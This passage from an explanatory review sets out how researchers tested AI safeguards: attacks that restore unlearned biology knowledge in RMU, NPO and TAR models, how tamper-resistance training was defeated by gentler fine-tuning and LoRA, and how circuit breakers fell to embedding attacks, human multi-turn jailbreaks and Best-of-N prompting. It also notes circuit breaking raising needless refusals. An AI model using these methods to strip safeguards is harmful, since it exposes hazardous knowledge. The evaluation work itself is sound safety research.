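The readout from inner layers uses the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into a prediction as if that layer were the last. RMU looks the most thorough of the three methods on this test, since even its best layer gives answers close to chance, but each of the other five attacks recovered more from RMU than from either of the other models. Removing the misleading directions from the activations while the model ran restored the biology score to its original level without changing the weights.

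RMU's design probably explains the contrast. It adds noise early in the network, which spoils readouts from every later layer, but it changes few layers, so most of the weights that store the facts are unchanged. Those weights work again once an attacker removes the noise, so a failed probe is poor evidence that knowledge is gone.

The prefix attack shows why attackers must adapt to the defence. Li and colleagues had used a standard search called GCG, which failed against the unlearned model. Łucki and colleagues explain that GCG works poorly when activations are noisy, so its failure can make noise-based unlearning look robust. They changed the search to find a prefix that would stop the model from detecting the subject and adding noise. They tuned the prefix on only six questions, but it raised the score on the full set by 24 points. Six questions can't supply the answers to hundreds of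 others, so those answers must already have been in the model.

A model can recover its test score without becoming a useful assistant. With some prefixes, the RMU model held a conversation about the test questions but gave confident wrong answers. The prefixes that recovered the most knowledge did not always restore readable text. Retraining the model and removing directions are more worrying than prefixes, because they left the general MMLU score almost unchanged, at 57% to 58%.

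NPO resisted most of the attacks better, and the team saw signs that it had removed knowledge more deeply. Several of its recovered scores are close to 46%, which a model can get on this test by always picking the longest option, so they may overstate how much knowledge the attacks recovered. But NPO also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1% before any attack, so some of its resistance may come from damage to the whole model.

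### How to tell suppression from removal

If a model scores higher after retraining on hazardous papers, it may have recovered the unlearned knowledge or learned the subject from the papers. A tester can rule out the second explanation by training the model on text that doesn't contain the answers. If the score rises anyway, the knowledge was never removed from the weights.

Researchers call the return of unlearned knowledge after training on harmless text benign relearning. The tester can express the result as the share of the lost accuracy that comes back:

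*share recovered* = (*after attack* − *after unlearning*) / (*before unlearning* − *after unlearning*)

For the public RMU model and ten harmless samples, this is (61.6 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 31.7 / 34.5, or about 92%. The same calculation gives 80% for DPO and 66% for NPO.

The ten samples came from the general biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected but not used as their ordinary text. After training on them, the RMU model answered roughly 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly. The samples contained at most about 10,000 tokens altogether, which is too little text to teach so many separate facts, even if biology papers are not completely unrelated to biological hazards. The RMU model's samples were also plain text, so they gave it no practice at multiple-choice tests. The NPO and DPO models trained on samples written as multiple-choice questions, which makes their gains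 harder to interpret.

Running the same training on a model that never learned the subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did with Wikipedia articles, would further strengthen the test. If that model also improves, the training text or the test is leaking information.

A tester can also retrain the model on some of the removed facts and ask about the rest. Suppose a developer uses unlearning to remove 100 unrelated facts from a model, and the tester sets aside 20 of them. On four-option questions about those 20, the model gets 16 right before unlearning and 5 afterwards, which is what guessing would produce. The tester then trains it on the other 80. If it now gets 15 of the 20 right, it has recovered 10 of the 11 answers it lost, although the training contained none of them. If it still gets about 5, this test has found no sign of the missing facts.

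This test is closer to a real attack than training on Wikipedia, because an attacker may well have some texts on the forbidden subject. It is also more likely to restore suppressed knowledge, because the training directly reverses the model's tendency to fail on that subject. As with filtered models, the result is clear only if the facts are independent.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ran this test on RMU and two other unlearning methods. According to Łucki and colleagues, all three failed, even though the facts used for retraining were not directly related to the ones tested. Together with the results from harmless text, this is strong evidence against the claim that RMU removes knowledge.

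In both tests, a large recovery is good evidence of suppression, but a small one may only mean that the tester stopped too soon or chose poor settings. It may also mean that unlearning damaged the model so badly that it can no longer answer questions about anything, so the tester should check the general score too.

### The same weakness in other methods

Outsiders found the same failure in unlearning methods other than RMU. Łucki and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hu, Fu, Wu and Smith, which also found that fine-tuning could reverse unlearning. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and an older method, LLMU, with techniques that need no access to the weights. Putting filler text before a question brought back some unlearned knowledge, as did fine-tuning on harmless data, which some hosting companies allow. They recovered only a moderate amount, so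 a tester limited to these techniques would have underestimated how much knowledge remained in the weights.

Che and colleagues made the widest comparison, covering 65 models made up of eight checkpoints from each of their eight methods and the public TAR model. Each attack used at most 16 fine-tuning steps and 128 examples. For every method that left the model useful, the best attack recovered more than 30 percentage points on the biology questions. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

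The strongest attacks trained the model on biology papers, which could have taught it something, so the main evidence that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed is how quickly those attacks worked. A single update to the weights is very little training in which to learn a quarter of the test. The team also designed each of its other attacks to work on every question at once, so that the attack could not simply supply the right answer to each.

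ELM, an unlearning method that aims to erase a whole concept, had one of the best results before tampering. It lowered the biology score from 70% to 24%, below chance, and barely affected the model's fluency. The best tampering attack raised the score to 71%. For RMU, which the team retrained for the experiment, the best attack raised the score from 26% to 57%. That is less than Łucki and colleagues recovered from the public checkpoint, perhaps because the two teams had different copies of RMU, or because only Łucki and colleagues designed their attacks around it. An extra defence that trains RMU against disturbances to its activations did not help, as tampering still raised that version's score from 32% to 64%.

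Che and colleagues also checked how reliably tampering with a model gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can extract from it. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 models, but on the other five it underestimated what prompts could extract.

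### What defenders can reply

Li and colleagues have a good answer to part of this criticism. They offered RMU partly for hosted models, and none of the attacks on the weights refutes a claim limited to that setting. Users of a hosted model can't remove directions from its activations, and the company can apply unlearning again after a customer fine-tunes it. Approved researchers could have access to the original model, so that unlearning does not deprive them of legitimate knowledge.

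The reply is weaker against the prefix attack, which changes only the prompt. Its inventors needed the weights to find the prefix, but they could have found it on a public copy and then tried it on a hosted one. Li and colleagues also argued that unlearning protects a jailbroken model because the knowledge is no longer there to extract. If the knowledge is only suppressed, that advantage over refusal training disappears, and the company is again relying on attackers failing to find the right prompt.

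In principle, a safeguard that doesn't remove knowledge can still be worth having, depending on how much harder it makes an attack. RMU did stop the standard prompt search that Li and colleagues tried, but it adds very little difficulty against retraining. The attack with ten samples took about 30 small training steps, which anyone able to run the model could easily do. A developer who defends a safeguard on these grounds should therefore claim resistance to a stated amount of retraining and stop describing the knowledge as removed.

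### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods try to make unlearning last. One, which Fan, Jia and colleagues presented in 2025, borrows a technique called sharpness-aware minimisation. Ordinary unlearning adjusts the weights until the model fails on the hazardous subject, and this method also requires the model to keep failing after the most damaging small change to those weights. Training therefore involves searching both for the change that best restores the knowledge and for weights that withstand it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, presents the method as a link between robust unlearning and the shape of the loss around the final weights. The approach addresses the right problem, because relearning is a series of small changes, but an attacker can take many steps and move the weights further than the changes the developer trained against.

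The same survey describes a side effect that tests of relearning would miss. Some methods train a model to treat words from the hazardous texts as triggers, so the model answers a harmless question worse if it contains one of those words. Łucki and colleagues saw something similar in RMU, which is very sensitive to keywords and distorts everything that follows one in the prompt. This will hardly change an average score on general questions, since few of them contain the words.

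*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) aims both to erase knowledge and to make the model refuse to answer. Its WMDP experiments measure success by accuracy on WMDP's hazardous questions and on MMLU. RMU also did well on those measures, so good results on them would not show that a newer method removes knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) focuses on knowledge that leaks from a model's internal activations after unlearning, and proposes a remedy. Activations are worth checking, but RMU had already passed tests of that kind while the knowledge was still recoverable.

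Evaluation has improved more clearly. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) compares RMU, ELM, NPO and two newer methods, SimNPO and OrthoGrad, on two base models. For each treated model, it reports the highest score achieved by any jailbreak in a varied set, which suits a claim that no attack in the set will work. It also tests the models on questions at the boundary of the forbidden subject, where unlearning tends to do the most unintended damage. Jailbreaks do not change the weights, though, so a method that passes still needs a retraining test.

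It is unclear how many developers of newer methods have released the weights of the models they treated. For SimNPO, outsiders can at least download re-implemented versions from the OpenUnlearning collection. Che and colleagues published 64 of their models, including a set made with PB&J, a 2025 method. Attacks raised the PB&J models' biology score from 31% to 64%. A method known only from its paper may be better than these, but until its developers publish a checkpoint, critics can test only their own re-implementations.

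## Testing resistance to fine-tuning attacks

Most unlearning methods are easy to reverse, partly because their developers never trained the model to withstand further fine-tuning. In August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues published a prominent attempt to do this, called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They also released the protected models, which outsiders have since tested several times. The results depend heavily on how the testers set up the attack, and the developers and testers disagree about which set-ups are fair.

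### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

TAR first gives the model an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this safeguard is Random Mapping, which works much like RMU but gives each token in the vocabulary its own random direction. The model also trains on ordinary text at this stage to preserve its other abilities.

The next stage prepares the model for attack with two nested loops. In the inner loop, the developer plays the attacker and fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps. In the outer loop, the developer measures how safe the attacked copy is, then adjusts the original model so that a similar attack would leave it safer. The biology model went through 750 rounds of this. The training looks for weights *θ* that minimise

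*λ*₁ × mean over simulated attacks of *L*₁(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*₂ × *L*₂(*θ*)

- attack(*θ*) stands for the weights after a simulated attack.
- *L*₁, the tamper-resistance loss, is low if the attacked copy is still safe.
- *L*₂, the retain loss, is low if the model keeps its ordinary abilities before any attack.
- *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between the two. For the biology model they are 4 and 1.

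For dangerous knowledge, *L*₁ is the negative of the attacked copy's entropy on hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so the entropy can be at most ln(128,256), or about 11.8, when all tokens are equally likely. The developers also tried rewarding the attacked copy for being wrong. The attacker's error then rose sharply in the first few steps but soon fell, so the safeguard only delayed the attack. When they rewarded high entropy instead, the error eventually stayed high for all 64 steps.

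The retain loss combines the model's prediction error on ordinary text with the squared distance between its current activations on that text and those from before this stage.

Calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would be impractical for a model of this size. TAR instead calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack always shifted the weights by the same amount. Suppose an attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 1.4, and the attacked copy would be safer if that weight were slightly higher. TAR then raises the original weight a little above 2.0. This makes the training feasible, but the next attack, starting from the new weights, may shift them by a different amount.

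### The developers' own tests

In the final version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues report the following scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent. The last column gives the average score across 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Model | General knowledge | Biology before attack | Biology after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| untreated | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
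| simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| TAR with *λ*₁ = 1 | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| TAR with *λ*₁ = 4 | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Random Mapping hid the knowledge but did little to stop fine-tuning from recovering it. Nearly all the resistance came from training against simulated attacks, and giving those attacks more weight made the model lose some general knowledge.

For the model trained without Random Mapping, the attacks lowered the average biology score from 47.3% to 35.5%. Because the attacks trained the model on biology, this drop probably means they damaged it. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when a TAR model keeps a low biology score under attack, its general score is low too. They argue that preserving general ability is the attacker's responsibility, but honest users could also ruin the model if their training data contained forbidden material. Fine-tuning on clean data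 did work. Training on economics texts raised the model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on the forbidden biology questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

The 26 attacks differ in training text, learning rate, number of samples per step and optimiser, which is the rule for turning gradients into weight changes. Each attack lasts 500 steps, and its score is the average of three runs. Earlier versions of the paper described 28 attacks, most of 1,000 steps and some of 5,000, and reported average scores of 31.3% for TAR and 57.7% for RMU.

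During development, an attack that trained on hazardous and ordinary text in turn broke some intermediate versions of TAR. The developers added a similar attack to the inner loop, and the average score after attacks of this kind fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. They could therefore patch a weakness once they knew about it, but the result also suggests that a TAR model may be weak against attacks they did not simulate.

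The developers acknowledged one such weakness in the early versions. All the simulated attacks adjusted every weight in the model. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Two of the original 28 attacks used LoRA, and both got past the safeguard. The developers also cautioned that they had tested only fine-tuning, and that attackers can eventually get around any tamper resistance.

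A separate TAR model, trained to keep refusing harmful requests, was less successful. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, jailbreaks worked on it 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the untreated model. Before these attacks, jailbreaks worked more often on the TAR model (31.4%) than on the untreated model (14.7%).

### RepNoise and SEAM

RepNoise also appeared in 2024. Its developers started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already refused harmful requests, and tried to remove the information the model would need to answer them. Qi and colleagues give its loss as

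*L* = *L*ₒ − *α* × *L*ₕ + *β* × *N*

*L*ₒ is the model's prediction error on ordinary text, and *L*ₕ is its error on harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, the training makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. *N* measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise, and *α* and *β* set the relative weights of the terms. The training includes no simulated attacks. The developers reported that after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, the model still refused more than 90% of the harmful questions in their test. They warned that a high learning rate could overcome this resistance.

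SEAM, which followed in 2025, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient of the error on harmful answers and *g*ₒ the gradient of the error on ordinary ones. A small step of size *η* that improves the harmful answers changes the ordinary error by about

−*η* × (*g*ₕ · *g*ₒ)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposing directions, which makes the product negative and the change positive. If *g*ₕ is (3, 4), *g*ₒ is (−3, −4) and *η* is 0.01, the ordinary error rises by 0.25.

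The formula is accurate only for small steps near the released weights, so SEAM needs testing against long attacks as well as short ones. SEAM's trap also works only on an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Kuo and colleagues trained their own SEAM and TAR models and broke both without fine-tuning them.

### How the attack set-up changed the results

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues published tests of three released checkpoints: RepNoise, the first TAR biology model (TAR-Bio-v1) and its replacement (TAR-Bio-v2). They first repeated the developers' fine-tuning attacks with different random seeds. The published scores all fell within the range of five reruns, so nothing suggests that the developers misreported their results. But the range was wide, and the worst runs came close to undoing the safeguards.

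A developer who runs a fine-tuning attack only once can easily miss a vulnerability. If the attack succeeds in 30% of runs, one run will fail to reveal it 70% of the time. An attacker who tries five times has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once.

The choice of training program also affected the results. Both teams of developers had written their own, and Qi and colleagues replaced these with a widely used one from Hugging Face. With the same RepNoise checkpoint, data and main settings, the attack became more reliable and left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one. Attacks on TAR also became more stable. The programs differed in some smaller ways, such as which parts of the text counted towards the loss, so it is hard to say exactly what caused these changes.

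The researchers examined the attacker's error at each step to find out why some attacks on TAR failed. In the failed attacks, the first few gradients were enormous and the error rose sharply. They suspected that these large early updates broke the model. When they started the attack with smaller updates, the rise in error largely disappeared and the biology score recovered in run after run. TAR's protection may therefore depend on early instability in fine-tuning, which a careful attacker can avoid.

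Tamirisa and colleagues interpret a similar pattern differently. During one of their attacks, the model's entropy stayed close to the maximum for about the first 200 steps. The outer loop trains for this, and they take it as clear evidence that the method works as intended. Both accounts could be true, since large early updates may push the model into this high-entropy state. But if an attacker can avoid that state just by starting with smaller updates, the protection is weaker than the developers' account suggests.

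Qi and colleagues also tested whether the safeguards had removed harmful information. Fine-tuning a RepNoise model on only 100 harmless questions and answers restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. This is strong evidence against the developers' explanation that RepNoise works by removing harmful information, because so little harmless text could hardly have put it back.

For TAR, they fine-tuned the model on text that its developers had wanted it to remember, and its score on the forbidden biology questions largely recovered. This is weaker evidence than the tests of RMU that the knowledge was still in the model, because the model may have learned some of it from the text. The developers had filtered the text for relevance to biology, and a language model had sorted it into samples to forget and samples to keep, so the samples to keep may have included some facts that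 help answer the questions. The attack also used about 64,000 samples, or about one and a half passes through the set of 42,426, which gave the model far more opportunity to learn than the ten samples used in the tests of RMU.

### Changing the prompt and the measures

Even without fine-tuning, TAR-Bio-v1's score depended on the format of the questions. The standard WMDP test presents each question as plain text and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D. The model scored about 25% this way. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions in Llama 3's conversation format. The model replied in sentences, so GPT-4o and, separately, human readers identified which option it had chosen. Its score rose above 45%.

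A model that always picks the longest option would score about the same, so this result alone does not prove that the model still knew the biology. But it shows that a near-chance score under the standard format is poor evidence of ignorance. TAR-Bio-v2 did not have this problem.

The choice of general tests also affected how much damage TAR seemed to do. The developers had measured ordinary ability with MMLU, which is multiple-choice. Qi and colleagues added tests in which the model has to write out an answer. The table shows scores in per cent. In the last two rows, a higher score means the model answered more harmful requests.

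| Test | Untreated | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The TAR models often wrote nonsense, which a multiple-choice test can miss. They were also more likely to help with harmful requests in general, perhaps because the new training had weakened Llama's original tendency to refuse. A developer who reported only the MMLU and WMDP scores would have missed both problems.

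The replacement model, TAR-Bio-v2, hid the forbidden subject better than TAR-Bio-v1 on most of these tests, but its answers about harmless biology were worse and often did not make sense. The researchers asked each model 100 questions such as "What is microbiology?" and measured the perplexity of the answers, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text. Fluent writing usually has low perplexity. The average was 3.8 for the untreated model, 5.0 for TAR-Bio-v1 and 16.4 for TAR-Bio-v2.

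Finally, Qi and colleagues objected to averaging the attacks. Of the 28 attacks in the early paper, 20 fine-tuned the model on the same collection of text with different settings, and only two used LoRA. If the two LoRA attacks raised a model to 65% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the average would be about 28%. That would look like an almost complete defence, even though an attacker who knew about LoRA would use it and reach 65%.

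### The replacement checkpoint and the revised claim

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) first released TAR models on 7 August 2024, according to *tamper-resistance*, the project's code page. On 14 October they announced TAR-Bio-v2 and asked people to use it for evaluations. They explained that the conversational data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities had been contaminated with a good deal of the biology the model was supposed to forget, so one part of the training had worked against another.

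Qi and colleagues had already finished testing TAR-Bio-v1 by then, and they describe the new release as independent of their work. At the developers' request, they made TAR-Bio-v2 the default in their paper, so their results on random seeds and attack settings apply to the corrected model.

The final version of the TAR paper cites the outside tests, so it came after them. In it, Tamirisa and colleagues confirm that resistance at 1,000 steps varies with the order in which the attacker shuffles the training text. They also report that, in their original experiments, Hugging Face's data-loading software ignored the random seeds they chose and used a default one. As a result, every shuffling order in their tests had already occurred in the simulated attacks used to train the model to resist.

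With the fault corrected, resistance was still consistent over 500 steps for nearly all of the developers' attacks, and they adopted that length for the tests they report. Early versions of the paper had described a reasonable attacker as one who fine-tunes for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. The abstract claimed resistance to "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning in the first three versions and to hundreds in the final one. The outside tests, the developers' own corrected experiments or both could have prompted the new wording, but the order of events does not establish which.

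### The dispute over fair attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues treat tamper resistance as a matter of degree. They propose measuring progress by the number and strength of the attacks a safeguard withstands, and by that standard TAR was well ahead of the methods they compared it with. A defender of this view could add that any safeguard will eventually fail if a critic searches through enough attack settings. The developer can then add the successful attack to the inner loop of training, as the TAR team did during development.

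Qi and colleagues reply that security depends on the worst case, because developers can't control an attacker's random seed or settings. Patching protects only the next model, so it does not resolve this objection.

The objection about endless searching barely applies to the reruns, though it is fair in principle. Even if all five count towards the budget, they total 5,000 steps, which is within the upper limit the developers first gave. The searches behind the improved settings are harder to count, since one researcher can spend weeks finding a setting that everyone else, including attackers, can then use in a single run. A developer therefore can't rely for long on the effort that first search takes.

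LoRA is a simpler case because the developers had included it in their own list of attacks, so it was clearly within their threat model. They reported the failures and expected later work to fix them easily. Qi and colleagues accept that the developers disclosed the problem but object that the developers' security claims did not emphasise it. The LoRA results alone were enough to refute a claim worded "for every attack".

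The two sides partly agree. Qi and colleagues accept that a safeguard can be useful if it makes attacks harder or stops ordinary users from removing it by accident. They ask developers to claim no more than that, and to state which changes to the model the claim covers. The TAR team's final claim comes closer to meeting this request because it specifies a much shorter attack.

Qi and colleagues ran their main fine-tuning attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps, so their results refute the original claim but don't settle the final one, that TAR holds for 500 steps. Shorter tests by Dahlgren and Muhamed and by Che and colleagues give the final claim some support, since the biology scores stayed fairly low. But the attacked models were often incoherent or had lost most of their general ability, so the low scores may be due as much to this damage as to TAR protecting the knowledge. A better test of the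 final claim would run the attack that starts gently for 500 steps, repeat it with several seeds, and report the highest biology score from a model that still writes fluently.

### A common set of attacks

A shared benchmark such as *TamperBench* can give both sides less choice of attack. *TamperBench* ran the same nine attacks on all 21 models. These included full fine-tuning, LoRA, fine-tuning on harmless data, and an attack that altered activations without changing the weights. The five defended models were all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

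The benchmark scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. Every model's average rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. A kind of fine-tuning that also teaches the model to respond to a jailbreak was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, which matters to developers who mainly want to prevent accidents.

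Of the five defences, TAR gave the clearest improvement, with a worst score of about 0.76 compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. The model defended with CRL kept its general ability and did somewhat better than the undefended model after fine-tuning on harmless data, averaging 0.26 compared with 0.35. CRL made almost no difference against malicious attacks.

TAR's small gain may come from weaker capabilities rather than stronger refusals. An attack counted as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its starting MMLU-Pro score, which was about 0.45 for the undefended model and only 0.18 for TAR. After an attack, the undefended model therefore had to score at least about 0.41, but TAR needed only about 0.16. Guessing scores roughly 0.1, because most questions have ten options. A model that scores 0.16 may give vague or unconvincing answers even when it has stopped refusing,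 and the benchmark would score them as less harmful.

The results also provide little evidence about TAR's main claim, which concerns knowledge of biology. *TamperBench* tested whether models keep refusing harmful requests, and the TAR paper had reported only a modest benefit for refusal.

The team also tested whether the defences had failed because the attacks were stronger than the defences' developers had planned for. They limited a LoRA attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its training data harmful. They also searched for better settings for two defences, a version of TAR from another project's code and a method called Booster. Against the weaker attack, this version of TAR lowered the harmfulness score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22, and Booster lowered that of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, neither defence kept any model's score below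 0.82.

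## Testing resistance to jailbreaks

Users of a hosted model can't retrain it, but they can keep looking for a prompt that gets past its safeguards. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced circuit breaking, a defence against such prompts, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They released two language models trained this way in June 2024. In July, other researchers reported breaking both, but no user of a hosted model could run their attack.

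### How circuit breaking works

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The model can still write the harmful answer, so a prompt that gets it past the refusal often gets the answer too. Circuit breaking is meant to take effect while the model is producing the harmful text. The developer trains the model on harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them, so that its activations turn away from their original direction. The developer also trains it on ordinary conversations, for which the activations should stay where they were. The training reduces

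*L* = *p* × max(0, cos(*M*₀(*h*), *M*(*h*))) + *q* × ‖*M*(*o*) − *M*₀(*o*)‖

- *M*₀(*h*) and *M*(*h*) are the activations for harmful text in the original model and in the model being trained.
- *M*₀(*o*) and *M*(*o*) are the activations of the same two models for ordinary text.
- cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
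- *p* and *q* set the balance between the two aims. At the start nearly all the weight is on *p*, and by the end the two are equal.

Suppose the original activations for a harmful passage are (3, 4). If training moves them to (4, 3), the cosine between the old and new activations is 24/25, or 0.96, so their direction has hardly changed. If training moves them to (−4, 3) instead, the cosine is 0 and the harmful passage no longer adds to the loss. Circuit breaking was developed from RMU, but the developer doesn't have to tune how far to push the activations, because any direction at right angles to the original will do.

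Zou and colleagues applied the method to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested both on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests and standard attacks. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model answered harmfully.

| Attack | Mistral | Mistral, treated | Llama | Llama, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| another model rewrites the prompt | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
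| gradient search for added text (GCG) | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| altered activations | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| altered input embeddings | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The developers had not trained the models against these particular attacks, although they chose some training settings by trying saved attack prompts. The treated models' general test scores fell by less than 1%. For Llama, needless refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% of requests, an increase that general tests would not measure.

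On the project's web page, Zou and colleagues promised protection from "strong, unseen adversarial attacks", but in the paper's conclusion they limited the claim to single-turn conversations, in which the user sends one message and gets one answer. They also called the embedding attack "unrealistically strong", but counted its low success rates as evidence for the defence.

### The embedding attack

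A language model first converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, called its embedding. A typed prompt can only use the embeddings stored for the model's vocabulary, but someone who has the weights can feed in any numbers and use the gradient to adjust them until the model starts to comply. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues used this kind of attack to recover the names of Harry Potter's friends.

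Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made three changes to the developers' own embedding attack and ran it on the released models. The first two, a different rule for turning gradients into adjustments and a different starting point for the search, raised the success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama. When they also generated several answers per attack instead of one, the rate reached 100% on both models. They had not tuned the settings, so the developers could have run the stronger attack with little extra effort.

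Schwinn and Geisler cautioned that the same attack had also worked on other models, so circuit breaking was no worse than the alternatives in this respect. They added that embedding attacks matter mainly when the attacker has the weights.

Other outsiders used the weights to search for text prompts that would break the model. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post from the research group Confirm Labs, observes that every attack in the original evaluation tried to force the model to begin its reply with a particular kind of sentence. When the researchers changed that sentence, they found the released model moderately vulnerable. A commenter objected that they had chosen the new sentence using one request and tested it on the same one, which is too little to show how often it would work. The researchers' other attack used the model's activations to guide the search, and it broke the model easily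 even when they required the prompt to be fluent.

### When a white-box break counts against a claim about prompts

An embedding attack feeds the model numbers that usually correspond to no text, so even a 100% success rate does not refute a claim about how the model responds to text prompts. A developer who serves the model through a web page can fairly reply that customers cannot enter those numbers.

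That reply fails if white-box access yields a prompt that anyone can type, like the prefix that Łucki and colleagues found for RMU. One such prompt refutes the claim that no prompt can jailbreak the model, regardless of how the attacker found it. If the claim covers only attackers without the weights, the critic has to find the prompt on another public model and show that it also works on this one.

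A successful white-box attack can also refute a developer's explanation of why a defence works. Zou and colleagues described circuit breaking as removing a model's ability to produce harmful outputs, and argued that the defence therefore didn't depend on which attack was used. But the embedding attack only pushes the model towards an agreeable opening. The rest of the answer must come from the model, so the model still had the ability. For the two released checkpoints, Schwinn and Geisler refuted both this explanation and the reported resistance to embedding attacks.

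In other cases, a white-box break is only evidence that prompts might also break the model, and that evidence can be weak. If nearly every model fails an embedding attack, a model that could resist all prompts would probably fail it too, so the failure is little evidence that prompts would work. The results of Che and colleagues suggest that the success rate of a tampering attack is a rough upper limit on the success rate of prompts. Even if it is, prompts might succeed only 5% of the time on a model where tampering succeeds 100% of the time.

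This case was more useful as a warning about the developers' testing. They had reported a success rate near 10% for an attack that could reach 100% after a few easy changes. They might also have run their prompt attacks at weak settings, which outsiders could check without special access.

### What prompts and people achieved

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced human testers attack the treated Llama through a chat interface, without access to the model's internals and with at most 30 minutes per attempt. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests. They succeeded on 51.7%, whereas six automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3%. The average successful attempt took about 14 minutes. The team counted a success only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o accepted it, so generous marking is unlikely to explain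 the gap.

The human testers did even better against Cygnet, a hosted model that combines circuit breaking with other safeguards. They reached a 70.4% success rate, whereas Cygnet's developers had reported 0% for every prompt attack they tried. The two figures are not strictly comparable because they may come from different system prompts (the standing instructions given to a hosted model), but the developers' automated results still gave almost no indication of how often human attackers would succeed.

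This experiment does not quite refute the claim in the paper. Zou and colleagues claimed resistance only for single turns, and about 92% of the successful attacks on HarmBench, across the four defences in the study, took more than one turn. But a person using a chat service can send more than one message, so the claim was too narrow to support much confidence in a deployed product.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attack that used only single-turn requests. The researchers made small random changes to each request and sent up to 10,000 variations, stopping when the model complied. They needed only the model's written answers. The attack worked on 52% of 159 requests against the treated Llama and 94% against a similar Llama without the defence. It also reached 67% on Cygnet after they adjusted the system prompt.

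Zou and colleagues set no limit on the number of attempts, so these results count against their claim. They would not count against a claim limited to, say, 20 attempts. A hosting company could try to enforce such a limit by watching for repeated requests. Chance plays a large part in the attack. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about a fifth of the time.

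Repeated attempts also give an automatic judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, generated 100 answers to each unchanged request. A keyword-matching judge counted every request as a success, but a language model following a stricter marking scheme counted half. Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem by reading every answer their judge flagged.

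*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), published in October by a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, reported the most complete break. The team trained a language model to write jailbreaks, rewarding it according to how the target responded. Against circuit breakers, it succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tried. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether the defence could be beaten, not how much computation that would take.

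Prompts eventually defeated circuit breaking, as the white-box results had suggested they might. But the embedding attack's 100% success rate was a poor measure of how useful the defence was in practice. Human testers found the treated Llama harder to break than any of the three other defended models they tried, and random variations worked on it much less often than on an undefended Llama.

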